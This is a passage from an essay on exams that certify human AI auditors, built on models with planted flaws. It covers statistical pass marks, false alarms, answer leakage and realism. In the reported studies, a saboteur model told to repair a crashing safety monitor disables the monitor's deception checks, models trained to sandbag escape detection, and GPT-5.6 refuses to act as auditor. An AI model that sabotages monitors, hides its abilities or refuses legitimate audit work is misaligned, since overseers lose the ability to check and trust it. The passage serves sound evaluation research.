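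The program's overall summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the individual conversations in which the other two misbehaved, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor had switched off the monitor's checks for deception.

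This is useful evidence that an experienced person can add to an agent's work, but the test involved only one person and five models. The harmless models also behaved more erratically than commercially available Claude models. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that with a better-behaved model for comparison, the program alone would have caught all the saboteurs. Newer agents may also combine evidence better than the January 2026 agent did.

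Bowman's task could be adapted for an exam. The candidate would receive an agent's reassuring summary and the conversations behind it, some of which contradict the summary. The examiners would run the same agent alone and give credit only for what the candidate added. As with doctors who check AI advice, candidates should first judge a few conversations without AI.

Setting up the agent is another skill worth testing. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that the background material given to an AI auditor can affect what it brings out of a model. GPT-5.6 refused to act as the auditor, which made some of the planned comparisons impossible. A careless evaluator might record such a refusal as a test that found no problems. An examiner could include a few failed runs and see whether the candidate notices that they contain no evidence about the model being audited.

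### How many flaws an exam needs

A short exam gives only a rough estimate of how many flaws an evaluator would miss. If an evaluator finds eight out of ten planted flaws, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 49% to 94%. They could therefore miss anywhere from about 6% to 51% of similar flaws.

Showing that someone misses very few flaws takes a far longer exam. If an evaluator misses 5% of flaws, the chance of finding all *n* flaws in an exam is 0.95 to the power *n*. This chance drops below 5% when *n* reaches 59, so a candidate has to find 59 out of 59 flaws to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20. An exam that allows one or two misses needs even more flaws.

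| Misses allowed | Planted flaws needed | Chance that an evaluator who misses 2% passes | Time at 24 minutes a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 24 hours |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 37 hours |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 50 hours |

The time estimate assumes that candidates work at Bowman's pace and that each model has one flaw. Those flaws were fairly obvious. At three days per model, as in the hidden-objective experiment, testing 59 models would take 177 days. The shortest exam in the table would also fail 70% of evaluators who miss only one flaw in 50, so certifiers are unlikely to adopt it.

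A ten-flaw exam can still separate good evaluators from poor ones. If the pass mark is seven, someone who finds 80% of flaws in the long run will pass 88% of the time, and someone who finds 40% will pass about 5% of the time. That is a much sharper distinction than employers can draw from a CV. The certificate should give the score with its range of uncertainty, so that nobody takes a pass to mean that the holder finds every flaw.

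The exam loses this power if candidates can secretly use an agent. Agents using the best tools find the flaw in roughly 58% of all AuditBench models and 87% of the easier half. An agent with a 58% chance of finding each flaw would pass the exam alone about 33% of the time, and one with an 87% chance would pass 97% of the time. AuditBench allows ten guesses, so the same agents would do worse if they had to commit to one answer.

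Like a test of whether people catch AI errors, the exam also needs sound cases, which here are models with no planted flaw. Suppose one real model in 20 has a serious flaw, and an evaluator finds 80% of these flaws but also raises false alarms about 30% of sound models. Only 12% of this evaluator's alarms would be real, and a developer would soon start ignoring them. Bowman cleared both harmless models, but two are far too few to measure a false-alarm rate, because even an evaluator with a rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of clearing both.

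Vague findings should be marked strictly. In one test in *Distill to Detect* (2026), an AI auditor looking for a planted bias got credit only if its final report named the exact preference, such as one for owls or for Fanta. Concluding that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. Examiners could also require human candidates to supply the conversation that convinced them, which would make lucky guesses less likely to earn credit.

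### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

The case for planted flaws is weakest at extrapolation, the step in Kane's argument from exam performance to performance at work. Researchers usually plant one clear fault through a short period of extra training. A real fault may develop gradually, appear only in rare situations or combine several unwanted behaviours. Candidates will also look harder in an exam than they might on the twentieth routine evaluation of the year.

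The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide, which made them easier to catch. They also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to detect them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers trained some models to underperform deliberately under certain conditions, and the team looking for them could not reliably tell them from ordinary ones. An evaluator who passes an exam on open sabotage may therefore still fail to detect a model that conceals its abilities.

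Failing such a test is easier to interpret than passing it. A person who can't find open sabotage, even with good access and enough time, is unlikely to find something subtler. For now, planted flaws are better for ruling out weak evaluators than for certifying that someone can find any flaws hidden in a real model.

Certifiers could make the exam more realistic by using real incidents, such as monitor failures and break-ins that developers have discovered. They could also check whether exam scores predict success on real models by having two teams examine the same model separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 genuine problems, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, which suggests that it found about half of all the problems. Since it found 10, there are probably about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so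 they missed about four.

This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all the problems are about equally easy to find. If both teams use the same AI agent, they will tend to find the same problems, and the estimate will be too low. With enough pairs of teams, researchers could still see whether teams with high exam scores find more real problems than the others.

### Keeping the answers secret

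Planted-flaw exams are unusually vulnerable to leaks, because there is only one answer to memorise for each model. Sheshadri and colleagues published the AuditBench models for others to study. A candidate who had memorised the list of 14 behaviours and could make ten guesses would be right 71% of the time without looking at the model, which is better than the agent did with its best tool. With only one guess, the candidate would be right about 7% of the time.

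The certifier would therefore need to plant new flaws for each sitting and stop people from taking models away. New flaws are fairly easy to produce, since AI systems can write most of the training material. For each behaviour, AuditBench used either 3,000 sample conversations that showed it or 40,000 documents that described it. The certifier would also have to confirm that the model misbehaves as intended, as AuditBench did, or candidates could lose marks for failing to find a flaw that isn't there.

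New flaws will differ in difficulty, so 7 out of 10 in March might be a better result than 8 out of 10 in September. The certifier could run the same AI agent on both sets and use its success rate as a rough guide to their difficulty. But a flaw that is hard for an agent to find may be obvious to a person, as the saboteurs were to Bowman. The certifier would also need to try each set on a few experienced evaluators, who could not then take that version as candidates. The field is small, so finding these evaluators may be harder than making the flawed models.
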